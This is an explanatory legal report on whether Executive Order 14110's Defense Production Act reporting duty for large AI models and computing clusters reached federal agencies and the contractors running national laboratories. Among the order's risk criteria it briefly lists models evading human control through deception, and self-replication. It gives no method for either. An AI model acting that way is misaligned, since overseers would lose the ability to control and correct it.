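# Government AI developers and the Defense Production Act reporting requirement of Executive Order 14110

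## The 2023 reporting requirement and the government's own AI developers

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Section 4.2 instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require the developers of the largest AI models and the holders of the largest AI computing clusters to report to the federal government. The authority for this requirement came from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry and demand information from it for national defense.

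The obvious targets of the reporting requirement were private companies such as OpenAI and Google. But the federal government also owns some of the fastest computers in the world, and scientists employed by the government or its contractors train AI models on them. In this report, a government developer is a federal agency that trains models on these computers, or a laboratory that does so for an agency. Section 4.2 neither explicitly requires government developers to report nor explicitly exempts them.

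### What the order required

Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to impose the requirement. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets one reporting duty for those who build models and another for those who possess large computing clusters.

The reporting duty for models applied to companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models trained on broad data, usable in a wide range of contexts, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and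 exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards against misuse.

Such a company had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, what training it was doing or planning and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how it guarded them. The weights are the model's trained parameters, so anyone who copies them has the model. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what it had done to make the model safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to write the guidance for those tests. Until the guidance existed, companies were to report any red-team results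 they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The reporting requirement for computing clusters covered many more kinds of holder than the requirement for models, but called for much less information. "Companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whatever its purpose. The requirement for models applied only to companies, and this difference in wording is important for government developers.

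Section 4.2(b) directed the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions that would trigger a report, and set interim thresholds. For models, the threshold was more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. For computing clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with further conditions on networking and location. The biological threshold fits a little awkwardly with the definition above, since a model trained only on DNA is not obviously usable in a wide range of contexts, but Section 4.2(b) nonetheless covers "any model" over the threshold.

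The Commerce Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence when setting the conditions for reporting. Most of these officials oversee large computers. The Energy Department, which has the best-known ones, appears in section 4.2 only as an adviser on those conditions.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA, an industrial-mobilisation law, in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) traces its design to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. Four of its seven original titles, including the powers to requisition property and to fix wages and prices, lapsed in 1953. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the three that remain. Title I lets the President put government orders ahead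 of a supplier's other customers, Title III lets the President pay for new production capacity, and Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including section 705, the information power behind the AI reports. According to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the President may obtain information and require reports from "any person" as needed to administer the Act, including for studies of what American industry could supply in support of national defense. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The government may not publish information given in confidence unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defense.

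Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress had done 53 times by 2023. The latest renewal, section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill (H.R. 6500) that Congress passed in September 2026, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The President signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The text of section 705 gives the President the information power for two years beyond the life of the Act.

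Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it. BIS normally uses it for industrial base assessments, which are mandatory surveys of a sector to find out, for instance, whether the country is losing the capacity to make something the armed forces need. The AI requirement was an unusually ambitious assessment of this kind. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that it expected them to need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. BIS said the government therefore had to know how many US companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defense work. It added that adversaries might steal or misuse the models.

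Much of this is a case for surveying suppliers, and it applies less well to a government laboratory. The risk of theft is the same whoever holds the weights. But the government should not need a subpoena power to find out what its own laboratories have. Section 705 seems consistent with this, since it requires the President's regulations to ensure that nobody uses the power where a federal agency already has adequate data.

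### Operations, clusters and peak speed

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The common abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation. Floating point is a way for computers to store fractions and very large numbers as a fixed number of digits scaled by an exponent. The order also counts operations on whole numbers, so a developer could not get under a threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

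To train a neural network, a chip mostly repeats one step over and over, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. The 2024 BIS proposal would have counted each step as two operations, as is standard in the industry. Counting it as one would halve the total for the same training run.

Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run, and the 10^26 and 10^23 thresholds apply to this total. A cluster is a set of machines with links fast enough for them to work on a single job. Its threshold is a speed, in operations per second.

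The order uses the chips' theoretical peak speed, which is the most operations per second they could perform if they were never idle. Training runs fall well short of this peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. The peak is practical for a reporting rule because the owner can calculate it without measuring anything, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed per chip on the specification sheet.

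Section 4.2(b) gives its threshold in "integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI" but doesn't specify a number format, meaning the number of bits used to store each number. This matters a good deal for government machines because a chip has a different peak speed for each format. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit number, but the circuit that multiplies it is smaller and the chip has half as much data to move. Designers can therefore fit more of these circuits into the same area and keep them supplied from the same memory. On chips made for AI, halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed.

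Take an imaginary chip that performs 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10^15 in 8-bit, and put 60,000 of them in one cluster:

- 16-bit peak: 60,000 × 10^15 = 6 × 10^19 operations per second, which is under the 10^20 threshold.
- 8-bit peak: 60,000 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which is over it.

The same building is reportable or not, depending on which line of the specification sheet its owner reads. Now suppose that the owner trains a model on the whole cluster in 16-bit arithmetic, at 40 per cent utilisation. The time needed to reach 10^26 operations is

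10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^19 × 0.4) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or about 48 days.

So a cluster below the reporting threshold for clusters can still train a model that exceeds the threshold for models in seven weeks. The same cluster would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in about 70 minutes. Any organisation with a machine in this class has the capacity to cross the biological threshold, so whether it did depends on whether it ran a training job that large.

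The headline performance ratings of scientific supercomputers usually refer to 64-bit arithmetic, because simulations of weather or nuclear weapons need that precision. AI training can use lower precision, at which the same machine performs more operations per second, so comparing the 64-bit rating directly with the 10^20 figure makes the machine look much further from the threshold than it is.

### Who the government's developers are

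The Department of Energy's national laboratories house the government's most famous supercomputers. Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which has its main sites in Pittsburgh and in Morgantown, West Virginia. In *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*, Anderson, then the laboratory's director, presents it as the only one that the government both owns and operates.

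The contractors are a mixed group. An October 2020 list from the National Laboratory Directors' Council, NLDC (2021), shows that UT-Battelle, LLC runs Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC runs Livermore in California. Princeton University runs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The Department of Energy (2024) credits this type of contract with much of the laboratories' lasting vitality. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff, which makes it easier to recruit scientists.

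This arrangement is awkward for a reporting rule. A training run at a national laboratory may involve a computer that the government bought, a company that operates it, and a visiting university team that runs the project. The order placed its duties on whoever "develops" a model and whoever "acquires, develops, or possesses" a cluster, and those verbs may not all apply to the same party.

Federal agencies can also train models with their own employees, on their own hardware or on rented computers. When an agency rents from a commercial cloud company, the company possesses the cluster and would have had to report it if it was large enough, whether or not the requirement applied to the agency. Whether anyone had to report the model is a separate question, because the agency is developing it.

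The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are the hardest to assess. The Defense Department runs supercomputing centres for its own scientists and engineers. Intelligence agencies also have their own computing, but they publish very little about its size or use, and public evidence shows much less about them than about the Energy Department.

### Dates and open questions

The requirement had a short life:

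- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order.
- 26 January 2024: BIS sends a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.
- 11 September 2024: BIS publishes a proposed rule that would make reporting quarterly.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order.

BIS sent the survey to companies two days before the 90-day deadline. It is the only collection of information under section 4.2(a) that BIS describes in the proposal.

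Whether government developers escaped a reporting duty or never had one depends partly on whether the requirement covered federal agencies or the contractors that run national laboratories, and partly on whether any government machine or training run was large enough to trigger it. Both conditions had to be met, so if no machine or model was large enough, the legal question made no practical difference during the 15 months the order was in force. A further question is what government developers have built since January 2025 that they might have had to report if the order had survived.

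## What the legal texts say about federal agencies

A federal agency owed the Commerce Department a report under section 4.2 only if someone had the legal power to demand reports from agencies and used it on them. There is a reasonable argument that the power existed, but a much weaker one that Biden or BIS ever used it on agencies.

The DPA outranks the order, and the order outranks anything BIS wrote to carry it out, so the statute comes first.

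### "Any person" in the statute

Whether "any person" in section 705 of the DPA includes the Energy Department depends on the definition of "person" in section 702. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and "any other organized group of persons", along with their successors and representatives. It also includes "any State or local government or agency thereof". The federal government is not on the list.

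The *Defense Production Act of 1950* originally defined "person" to include private bodies, "the United States or any agency thereof", and other governments, their subdivisions and their agencies. A proviso exempted the United States and those other governments from the Act's punishments. In 1950, a federal agency therefore had the same duty as a private company to answer a demand for information, but it could not be punished for refusing.

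According to the editors' notes in the U.S. Code, Congress amended section 702 in 1953 and 1970 without changing the definition of "person". In October 1992 it replaced the whole section, and the new definition left out the words about the United States and the proviso about punishment. Congress has since renumbered the definition but has not altered it.

Congress removed the federal government from the existing definition but kept state and local governments. This is good but not conclusive evidence that it meant to leave federal agencies out. Congress rewrote every definition in the section at once, so the omission is weaker evidence of intent than an amendment striking only the reference to the federal government would have been. The list also begins with "includes", which in statutes normally introduces examples rather than a complete list.

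The loss of the proviso adds little to the evidence that federal agencies are no longer "persons". An agency outside the definition would need no exemption from punishment, but state governments lost the same exemption in the same rewrite and stayed in the definition.

The rule in section 705 against demanding data that a federal agency already has does not help settle whether agencies are "persons." The rule seems to separate agencies, which hold data, from persons, who must supply it. But Congress included the same rule in the 1950 Act, when "person" expressly included the United States, and the two provisions coexisted for 42 years.

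### The presumption about the sovereign

Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government unless the text or context affirmatively shows that Congress meant to include it. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in Return Mail v. Postal Service (2019). Return Mail, a company with a patent on a way of handling undeliverable post, had accused the Postal Service of infringing it. The Postal Service responded by asking the Patent Office to review the patent under a 2011 law that let "a person who is not the owner" request such a review. The Court held, six to three, that a federal agency was not a "person" and could not request one.

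The presumption makes the 1992 rewrite of the DPA more important. Before 1992, the Act named the United States, which overrode the presumption. Once Congress removed those words, the presumption applied again, and anyone arguing that the Act included agencies had to find an affirmative indication elsewhere.

The best evidence that "person" includes federal agencies is the clause on state and local governments, which shows that the Act's use of the term covers more than private parties. But the clause is weak support because it names two levels of government and omits the federal one. Long practice is another possible argument. The Postal Service made a similar one, citing a Patent Office manual that had long treated federal agencies as eligible for a related procedure, but the majority found this insufficient.

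### BIS's regulation of 2015

BIS nevertheless takes the broader view of the statute, and adopted it in a regulation eight years before Biden signed the order. *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (BIS, 2015) sets out the procedure for the bureau's mandatory surveys. Its definition of "person" copies the statutory one and adds "The Government of the United States" and any federal department, agency or commission.

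BIS based its legal argument on the word "includes". It reasoned that Congress had left the list open because the agency running the programme would need discretion to decide who was likely to have relevant information. BIS argued that it needed to include federal bodies because the government contributes a good deal to the industrial base through research, technology development, testing, manufacturing and repair. It added that it had historically interpreted the statute this way and did not consider the new wording a substantive change.

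BIS received two public comments on the regulation, and neither commenter challenged the point. One thought the DPA might be outdated, and the other wrote about the citizenship rights of corporations and the regulation of insurers.

*Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), still had the 2015 wording in June 2026. So the whole time the order was in effect, a regulation allowed BIS to send the Energy Department a mandatory survey.

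The regulation would probably not have held up in court if judges had given the 1992 deletion and the presumption their usual weight. BIS's explanation mentions neither. Since the Supreme Court decided Loper Bright v. Raimondo in June 2024, judges have also had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, without deferring to the agency that administers it. But it is unclear who would have sued. An agency that objected to a BIS survey would have complained to the White House, and BIS's reading could have prevailed within the executive branch for years without a judge reviewing it.

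Other federal definitions of "person" differ on whether they name federal agencies. An Energy Department regulation on oil supplies for national defense expressly includes any agency of the United States government. The department's *Person*, a definition from its internal directives, covers government-owned facilities that contractors operate and state, territorial, tribal and local governments, but does not name federal agencies. Neither definition governs BIS's surveys, but they suggest that officials who want to include federal agencies usually name them.

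Under BIS's 2015 regulation, the duty to report falls on a person who receives a survey or another request for information. Even on BIS's reading, then, an agency that was a "person" but received no request had no duty to report, regardless of the size of its computers.

The rule against duplicating federal data also limits what BIS could have asked an agency for, but BIS explained that a survey may ask for information that another agency possesses if that information is not available to BIS. If the Energy Department had already published a supercomputer's location and speed, BIS would have had no reason to demand a report of them. The rule would not have prevented BIS from asking about an unannounced cluster or the security arrangements around a model's weights.

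### Penalties against an agency

The penalties in the current text of section 705 make little sense when applied to a federal agency. An agency can't be imprisoned, and a fine would only move money from one federal account to another. In 1950 Congress dealt with this by exempting governments from punishment. BIS did not restore the exemption when it put the federal government back into its own definition. Read literally, its regulation would expose federal agencies to prosecution by the federal government, which BIS can't have intended.

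Civil enforcement against a federal agency would also be difficult. If a person ignores a survey, BIS may issue a subpoena, and the government may then ask a federal district court to enforce it. But section 706 puts the Attorney General in charge of all litigation under the Act, and the Attorney General would also normally defend the agency. Federal courts generally refuse to hear a case in which the same party is on both sides.

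Agencies may still have had a duty. The 1950 Act clearly imposes a duty without a penalty, and departments comply with many instructions that no court would enforce against them. The real sanction was political, so if the Energy Department had refused a BIS survey, the Commerce Secretary's remedy would have been to take the matter to the President.

### Companies and entities in the order

The President could get a report from a department without the DPA. The Energy Secretary works for him, and the Constitution lets him require a written opinion from the head of each executive department. He needed the DPA for private companies, which he could not command without a statute. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that executive orders typically direct officials and agencies, and that this one was notable for also placing obligations on private actors.

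So even if agencies are not "persons" under section 702, Biden could have told them to report. Whether he did depends on the wording of section 4.2(a), which differs for models and computing clusters.

The clause on models applied to "companies", and the Energy Department is not a company in any ordinary sense. The clause also required companies to provide their information "to the Federal Government", so an agency reporting under it would be giving information to the government it is part of.

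The clause on clusters supports including agencies much better, because it also covers individuals and "other organizations or entities", and an agency is plainly an organisation. The drafters had used the narrower word "companies" just above, so they presumably chose the broader wording on purpose. The cluster clause also doesn't name the federal government as the recipient, which avoids the odd result of the government reporting to itself. Its verbs fit too, since agencies routinely acquire and possess computers.

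The order's definitions also support this reading. They define commercially available information partly as data on sale to "governmental or non-governmental entities", so "entities" can include government bodies in this order. But the same phrase also helps the other side, because it shows that the drafters added the word "governmental" when they had government in mind.

The first argument against including agencies is based on the order of the words. Lawyers usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list based on the specific items before it. Companies and individuals are private, so on this reading "other organizations or entities" would mean other private bodies, such as universities, charities and partnerships.

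The order also has a separate term for federal bodies, "agency", which section 3(a) defines by reference to a federal records law, excluding independent regulatory agencies. The order uses this term repeatedly when it assigns work to the government, but not in section 4.2(a). The omission isn't decisive, since a body can be both an agency and an entity, but a drafter who wanted agencies to report their clusters could easily have named them.

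When the White House wanted something from a department, it said so directly. Section 4.1(b) required the Energy Secretary to plan and build tools for evaluating AI models, including their ability to produce outputs that pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Section 4.3(b) required the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security to run pilot projects using AI, such as large language models, to help find and fix flaws in government software. Each had to report the results to the President's national security adviser within 270 days of the order.

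The pilot projects are probably the most useful comparison in the order. They involved government AI work, carried a reporting duty, and appear in the same part as section 4.2. For them, Biden named the officials who had to report, the person they had to report to, and the deadline. It would be strange if he had imposed a second reporting duty on the same departments through the phrase "other organizations or entities".

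The order's handling of secrecy also suggests that the cluster clause wasn't meant to cover agencies. Section 4.1 exempts AI used in national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, from the guidelines on red-team testing, but section 4.2(a) has no such exemption. If the cluster clause covered agencies, then on its face an intelligence agency with a large enough classified machine would have had to disclose its location and total computing power to the Commerce Department. The drafters may have meant that or expected to deal with it later, but it seems likelier that they weren't thinking about government machines at all.

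The Energy Secretary's role as an adviser on the reporting thresholds is compatible with either reading. It shows that the White House saw the department as a source of expertise, but departments often help write rules that they must then follow.

Morrison Foerster quoted a press report in which a White House spokesperson described the mandate as enforceable and said it would apply to "all future commercial AI models in the US". The remark is not law, and it concerned models rather than clusters, but the word "commercial" suggests that the mandate was not meant to cover government developers such as a weapons laboratory.

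### The definitions in the proposed rule

The rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024 does not explicitly include or exclude federal agencies, but its definitions suggest that they are not covered.

BIS defined "company" as a corporation, partnership, association or "any other organized group of persons". It explained that the term was not limited to profit-making businesses and could include academic institutions and research centres. Most of this wording comes from the definition of "person" in the DPA and in BIS's 2015 regulation. BIS kept the language on organised groups but omitted the clause on state and local governments and its own regulation's clause on the federal government.

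That omission is hard to explain as an oversight. The proposal would have added a new section, 702.7, to the federal regulations directly after the 2015 definition, which includes the federal government.

A "covered U.S. person" would have had to notify BIS about both models and clusters, which would have ended the order's distinction between companies and other entities. BIS defined the term to include citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and any entity "organized under the laws of the United States" or of a jurisdiction within it.

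On a literal reading, the Energy Department is such an entity, because Congress created it by statute in 1977, in the Department of Energy Organization Act. But lawyers ordinarily use "organized under the laws of" to identify where a company or other body was legally formed, which distinguishes American firms from foreign ones. BIS gave organisations, companies and corporations as examples, and added that the term included foreign branches. This suggests a nationality test for private bodies, which would be an odd way to describe a cabinet department.

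The 2015 definition of "person" applies throughout that part of the regulations, so it would have governed the word in section 702.7 unless something more specific displaced it. But BIS gave "covered U.S. person" its own definition and put "individual" in brackets after the word "person" there. The 2015 definition therefore does not establish the broader reading.

In the proposal's explanatory text, BIS wrote that covered U.S. persons included all U.S. persons subject to section 4.2(a) of the order. If the order did not cover agencies, the proposal gave no independent reason to think that BIS would require them to report. BIS also wrote that at most 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, were likely to report.

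### Whether the DPA could support AI reporting at all

Some lawyers doubted that BIS could use the DPA to demand these reports from anyone. Soon after Biden signed the order, Morrison Foerster raised the question without answering it. The President's powers under the Act depend on its definition of "national defense", which covers military and energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and some other programmes. The question was whether reports on AI models were closely enough related to any of these.

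Ashley Mehra, then a student at Yale Law School, argued in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mercatus Center at George Mason University, 2025) that the Defense Production Act did not authorize the reporting requirement. Mehra accepted that section 705 is broad, but the President may demand only what is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defense. Past presidents used it for minerals, ventilators, masks and other tangible things that were scarce or urgently needed. AI was not scarce, and Mehra thought the reports looked more like groundwork for future regulation than help with defense production.

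Mehra also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress delegated a power of great economic or political significance unless it said so clearly. Mehra argued that the costs of detailed disclosure might be significant, and that the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures in 2024 showed how politically important the subject had become.

BIS's best answer is the text of section 705. According to BIS's 2015 regulation, Congress amended the section in 2003 to make clear that the power extends to studies of the industrial base's ability to support national defense. BIS and its predecessors had been running compulsory surveys since the mid-1980s. An industry study can be justified without a shortage, since one purpose of a study is to find out whether there is one. In the Federal Register, BIS argued that defense manufacturers would need dual-use foundation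 models. It also cited the DPA's finding that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its capacity to support national defense.

The statement of purpose in section 4.2(a), which sets out the reporting requirement, refers to national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure, and most of the information the section requires is about security and dangerous capabilities. This weakens Mehra's argument that the requirement had little to do with defense. The passages Mehra quotes in support, on discrimination, job losses and the labelling of AI-generated content, come from the order's general statements of purpose and policy in sections 1 and 2.

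The argument from reporting burden is not strong either. BIS estimated that the proposed rule would take all the new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Even ten times that would be little work for companies of this size.

BIS's earlier description of its surveys also weakens its position. In 2015 it called them "one-time exercises", but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", and the proposal would have made reporting quarterly. A standing duty to submit safety-test results also differs considerably from a questionnaire about machine tools. Section 705 allows the President to require "reports" and record-keeping without limiting how often, so it probably covers such a duty, but a court sceptical of the reporting requirement would have started with these differences.

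The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mehra thought courts would probably accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the President justified it by threats from foreign adversaries. This concedes that section 705 can reach AI developers, so the remaining dispute is about purpose and scope. BIS had the stronger argument on the 2024 survey and a less certain case on permanent quarterly reports. After Trump revoked the order, courts no longer had occasion to decide.

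If Mehra was right, the companies could have refused to report, but the President could still have ordered federal agencies to do so, because his authority over them does not come from the DPA.

### The stronger reading

Section 4.2(a)(i), which covered reporting on AI models, almost certainly did not require federal agencies to report. It applied to "companies," a word that does not describe federal agencies, and the federal government was the recipient of the reports.

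The requirement to report computing clusters probably did not cover federal agencies either, though the odds are perhaps only three to one. The phrase "other organizations or entities" is broad enough to include them, and an existing BIS regulation already treated them as persons it could survey. But the order commands departments directly elsewhere and does not mention classified machines, and the definitions BIS proposed do not mention federal agencies.

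In practice, federal agencies were even less likely to have a duty to report, because section 4.2(a) instructed the Commerce Secretary and bound nobody else until the Secretary acted on it. BIS described its 2024 survey as going to companies. A BIS letter sending the survey to a federal department would overturn this conclusion, as would a White House memorandum telling departments to report their clusters. Neither document would settle whether the operating contractors, many of which are plainly companies, had to report.

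## What the legal texts say about the contractors that run national laboratories

The order's wording fits the companies and universities that run national laboratories much better than the Energy Department. A contractor with a large enough computing cluster on its site would have had to report it if BIS had asked, even though the government owned the cluster. The texts are less clear about models that visiting scientists train there, and they contain no workable procedure for reporting classified machines.

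### How a contractor-run laboratory works

The arrangement began in the Manhattan Project, when the University of California began running the Los Alamos laboratory at the government's request. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university provided the employees and managers. The Energy Department and its predecessors used the same arrangement at most of their other laboratories, sometimes with industrial firms. A Honeywell subsidiary took over management of Sandia in 2017.

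Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Conformed Prime Contract Through Modification 1293* (2023) is a typical modern contract. The contractor, UT-Battelle, must be a separate corporate entity from its parents, the University of Tennessee and the Battelle Memorial Institute, and must exist solely to perform this contract. It employs everyone who does the work. It operates the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, where outside scientists can use the laboratory's supercomputers. The Department of Energy reimburses UT-Battelle's allowable costs and, from October 2020 to September 2024, offered it a performance fee of up to $14.9 million a year. The contract ran to 31 March 2025, so it was in force for the whole time that Executive Order 14110 was.

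### Six cases

The table shows how the texts apply to six kinds of government developer or machine. The "model clause" is section 4.2(a)(i) of the order and the "cluster clause" is section 4.2(a)(ii). A "duty" is a reporting duty that BIS could have imposed under those clauses, since nobody had to report until BIS asked.

| Case | Who develops the model | Who acquires or possesses the cluster | Relevant text | Result |
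|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department itself | Usually contractor staff or visiting researchers | The department takes title, but the contractor has possession | Cluster clause, if "entities" includes agencies | Probably no duty |
| UT-Battelle at Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle, or a visiting team | UT-Battelle | Both clauses | Duty for clusters and for its own models |
| University of California at Berkeley Lab | The university, or a visiting team | The university | Cluster clause, and the model clause if "companies" includes universities | Duty for clusters, and probably for its own models |
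| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Federal employees | The Energy Department | Same as for the department | Probably no duty |
| Vendor-owned machine on a laboratory site | Whoever runs the training job | The vendor, the operating contractor, or both | Cluster clause | Duty for the vendor; guidance needed on the contractor |
| Classified machine at a defence or intelligence agency | Agency staff or a contractor | The agency, or a company that runs the machine for it | Cluster clause for a company; probably none for the agency | Guidance needed |

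### Oak Ridge and Berkeley Lab

UT-Battelle is a limited liability company, so it is a company in the ordinary sense and a "person" under the DPA. The U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions* defines a "defense contractor" as any person who contracts with the United States to supply materials or services for the national defense. UT-Battelle's contract includes work of this kind, such as storing nuclear materials, supporting the safety of the nuclear stockpile and developing cyber security technology. BIS could easily have explained why a study of the defense industrial base should include the company.

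The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab). The university is a state body, so it fits the DPA's definition of "person", which includes state governments and their agencies. It also fits the cluster clause because it is an organisation. The word "companies" in the model clause is harder to apply, since few people would call a public university a company.

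The rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024 would have removed most of this doubt, because it defined "company" broadly enough to include universities. The proposed duty to notify BIS fell on any "covered U.S. person", so the definition matters mainly as evidence of how BIS understood "companies" in the order. But BIS may not have had such a broad meaning in mind when it chose the recipients of the 2024 survey that January.

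BIS expected only technology companies to exceed the thresholds, which is some evidence that it was not thinking about laboratory contractors. But BIS was estimating who had a large enough model or cluster at the time, to show that the rule would not burden small businesses. Its estimate doesn't imply that a contractor over the threshold would have been exempt.

Models are more complicated than clusters because much of the work at these laboratories belongs to visitors. Oak Ridge had more than 3,000 users across all its facilities in the 2018 fiscal year, and it has agreements with other agencies, companies, universities and international participants. When a visiting team chooses the data, designs the model and starts the training run, that team "develops" the model in the order's sense, rather than UT-Battelle, which supplies the computer.

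The proposed rule used a different verb, applying to a covered U.S. person "conducting" a training run. That could describe the visiting team, the contractor whose staff operate the machine, or both. The ambiguity would have mattered most for foreign users. A foreign university whose researchers used an Oak Ridge machine from abroad would not have been a covered U.S. person. If UT-Battelle was not conducting the run either, nobody would have had to report the model, even though it was trained on a US government computer. BIS would have had to issue guidance on this.

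### Whether a contractor is part of the government

A contractor might object that it acts only for the Energy Department, so a demand on it is really a demand on the department. The closest precedent is *United States v. New Mexico et al* (1982), a U.S. Supreme Court tax case about contractors at Sandia and Los Alamos.

New Mexico taxed the gross receipts of businesses in the state and the use of property they had bought elsewhere. The federal government sued to keep these taxes off most of the money three of its contractors handled. In 1977, two years into the lawsuit, it amended the contracts to state that each contractor acted as its agent for certain purposes. The Court still upheld the taxes unanimously. It held that a contractor shares the government's immunity from state tax only when the two are so closely connected that they cannot realistically be seen as separate entities, at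 least for the activity being taxed.

The Court noted that the two contractors that made purchases, Sandia Corporation and the Zia Company, placed orders in their own names and did not need approval for each one. The government had also disclaimed responsibility for injuries caused by the contractors' employees. The Court treated Sandia as separate from the government even though it received no fee and owned only $1,000 in United States bonds.

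UT-Battelle has a stronger claim to independence than Sandia Corporation had. It earns a fee, and its contract to run Oak Ridge National Laboratory requires it to sign subcontracts in its own name and bars it from binding the government through them. It must also accept notices of violation from federal and state regulators in its own name. It would be odd for a company that answers to regulators to claim that BIS had sent a survey to the wrong party.

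The tax case is only an analogy. The Court was protecting the balance between the states and the federal government. This difference mostly weakens the contractor's position, because there is no federal immunity to protect when BIS, a federal bureau, requests the information. But the Court was not interpreting the word "companies", and a president could have exempted laboratory contractors from a reporting requirement.

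### Ownership and possession of a cluster

A contractor doesn't own the machine and might also object on that ground, but this is probably irrelevant, because the cluster clause applies to whoever acquires, develops or possesses a cluster and doesn't mention ownership. The drafters distinguished ownership from possession in the model clause, which requires companies to report the "ownership and possession" of model weights.

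The Energy Department's standard contract clause on property, *970.5245-1 Property* (2024), also separates ownership from possession. When a contractor buys equipment and charges it directly to the contract, title passes straight from the vendor to the government. The contractor must still protect and inventory the government property in its "possession or custody". This version dates from December 2024, a month before Trump revoked the order, but *970.5245-1 Property* (2016) has the same rule on title.

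An operating contractor hires the staff, runs the machine from day to day and schedules the outside users, so "possesses" is the natural word for its relationship to the machine. A lawyer could still argue that the contractor has only custody, as a shop assistant has custody of the money in the till while the shop possesses it. The clause doesn't settle this, since it uses both words, but the contractor has far more control than a shop assistant.

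The Energy Department is in the opposite position, because it has title to a machine that another organization holds. If the cluster clause covered agencies, the department would have had to report because it "acquires" the machine. UT-Battelle might have acquired it too. In the New Mexico case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not become the purchaser just because title passed directly to it.

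Federal employees run the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the federal government owns, so there is no separate body for BIS to survey. The laboratory is a "research center" in everyday English, but that is a weak argument for treating it as a "company" under BIS's proposed definition. BIS offered research centers as examples of an "organized group of persons", and courts presume that such general terms exclude the federal government. As a result, two laboratories could have identical machines with the same owner, yet only the one run by a contractor would have had to report.

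The proposed rule also changed the order's wording in a way that might have exempted older machines. The order covers anyone who "possesses" a cluster, but the operative text of the proposal covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, which describes an event rather than a continuing state. A contractor that had run the same supercomputer for three years was not coming into possession of it. BIS probably didn't intend this, since the proposal's explanatory text asked for notifications from all covered U.S. persons "with models or clusters" over the thresholds. But the operative text would have been the law, so BIS would have needed to fix or explain it.

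### Machines that belong to a vendor

Sometimes a laboratory uses a computer that still belongs to its supplier. *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, under which the University of California runs Berkeley Lab, allows the cost of leasing equipment from other parties, with approval in some cases from the department's contracting officer. The standard rule on title wouldn't apply to a leased machine, because that rule covers equipment the contractor buys.

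If the vendor owns the machine and runs it with its own staff, the vendor is a company that possesses a cluster, wherever the building is. If the laboratory's staff run the machine under a lease, the operating contractor possesses it. The vendor still acquired or developed the machine, so on a literal reading both had to report it. Neither text explains how to avoid counting the same cluster twice.

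"Develops" is arguably broader still, since it could cover a company that designs and assembles a supercomputer for the government, even if the company hands over the machine on the day it is finished. On that reading, BIS could have learned about a new government machine from its manufacturer without having to decide whether agencies were "entities". The order doesn't define "develop", and the proposal applies the word to clusters without explaining it, so a manufacturer would have had good reason to ask BIS whether building a machine for someone else counted.

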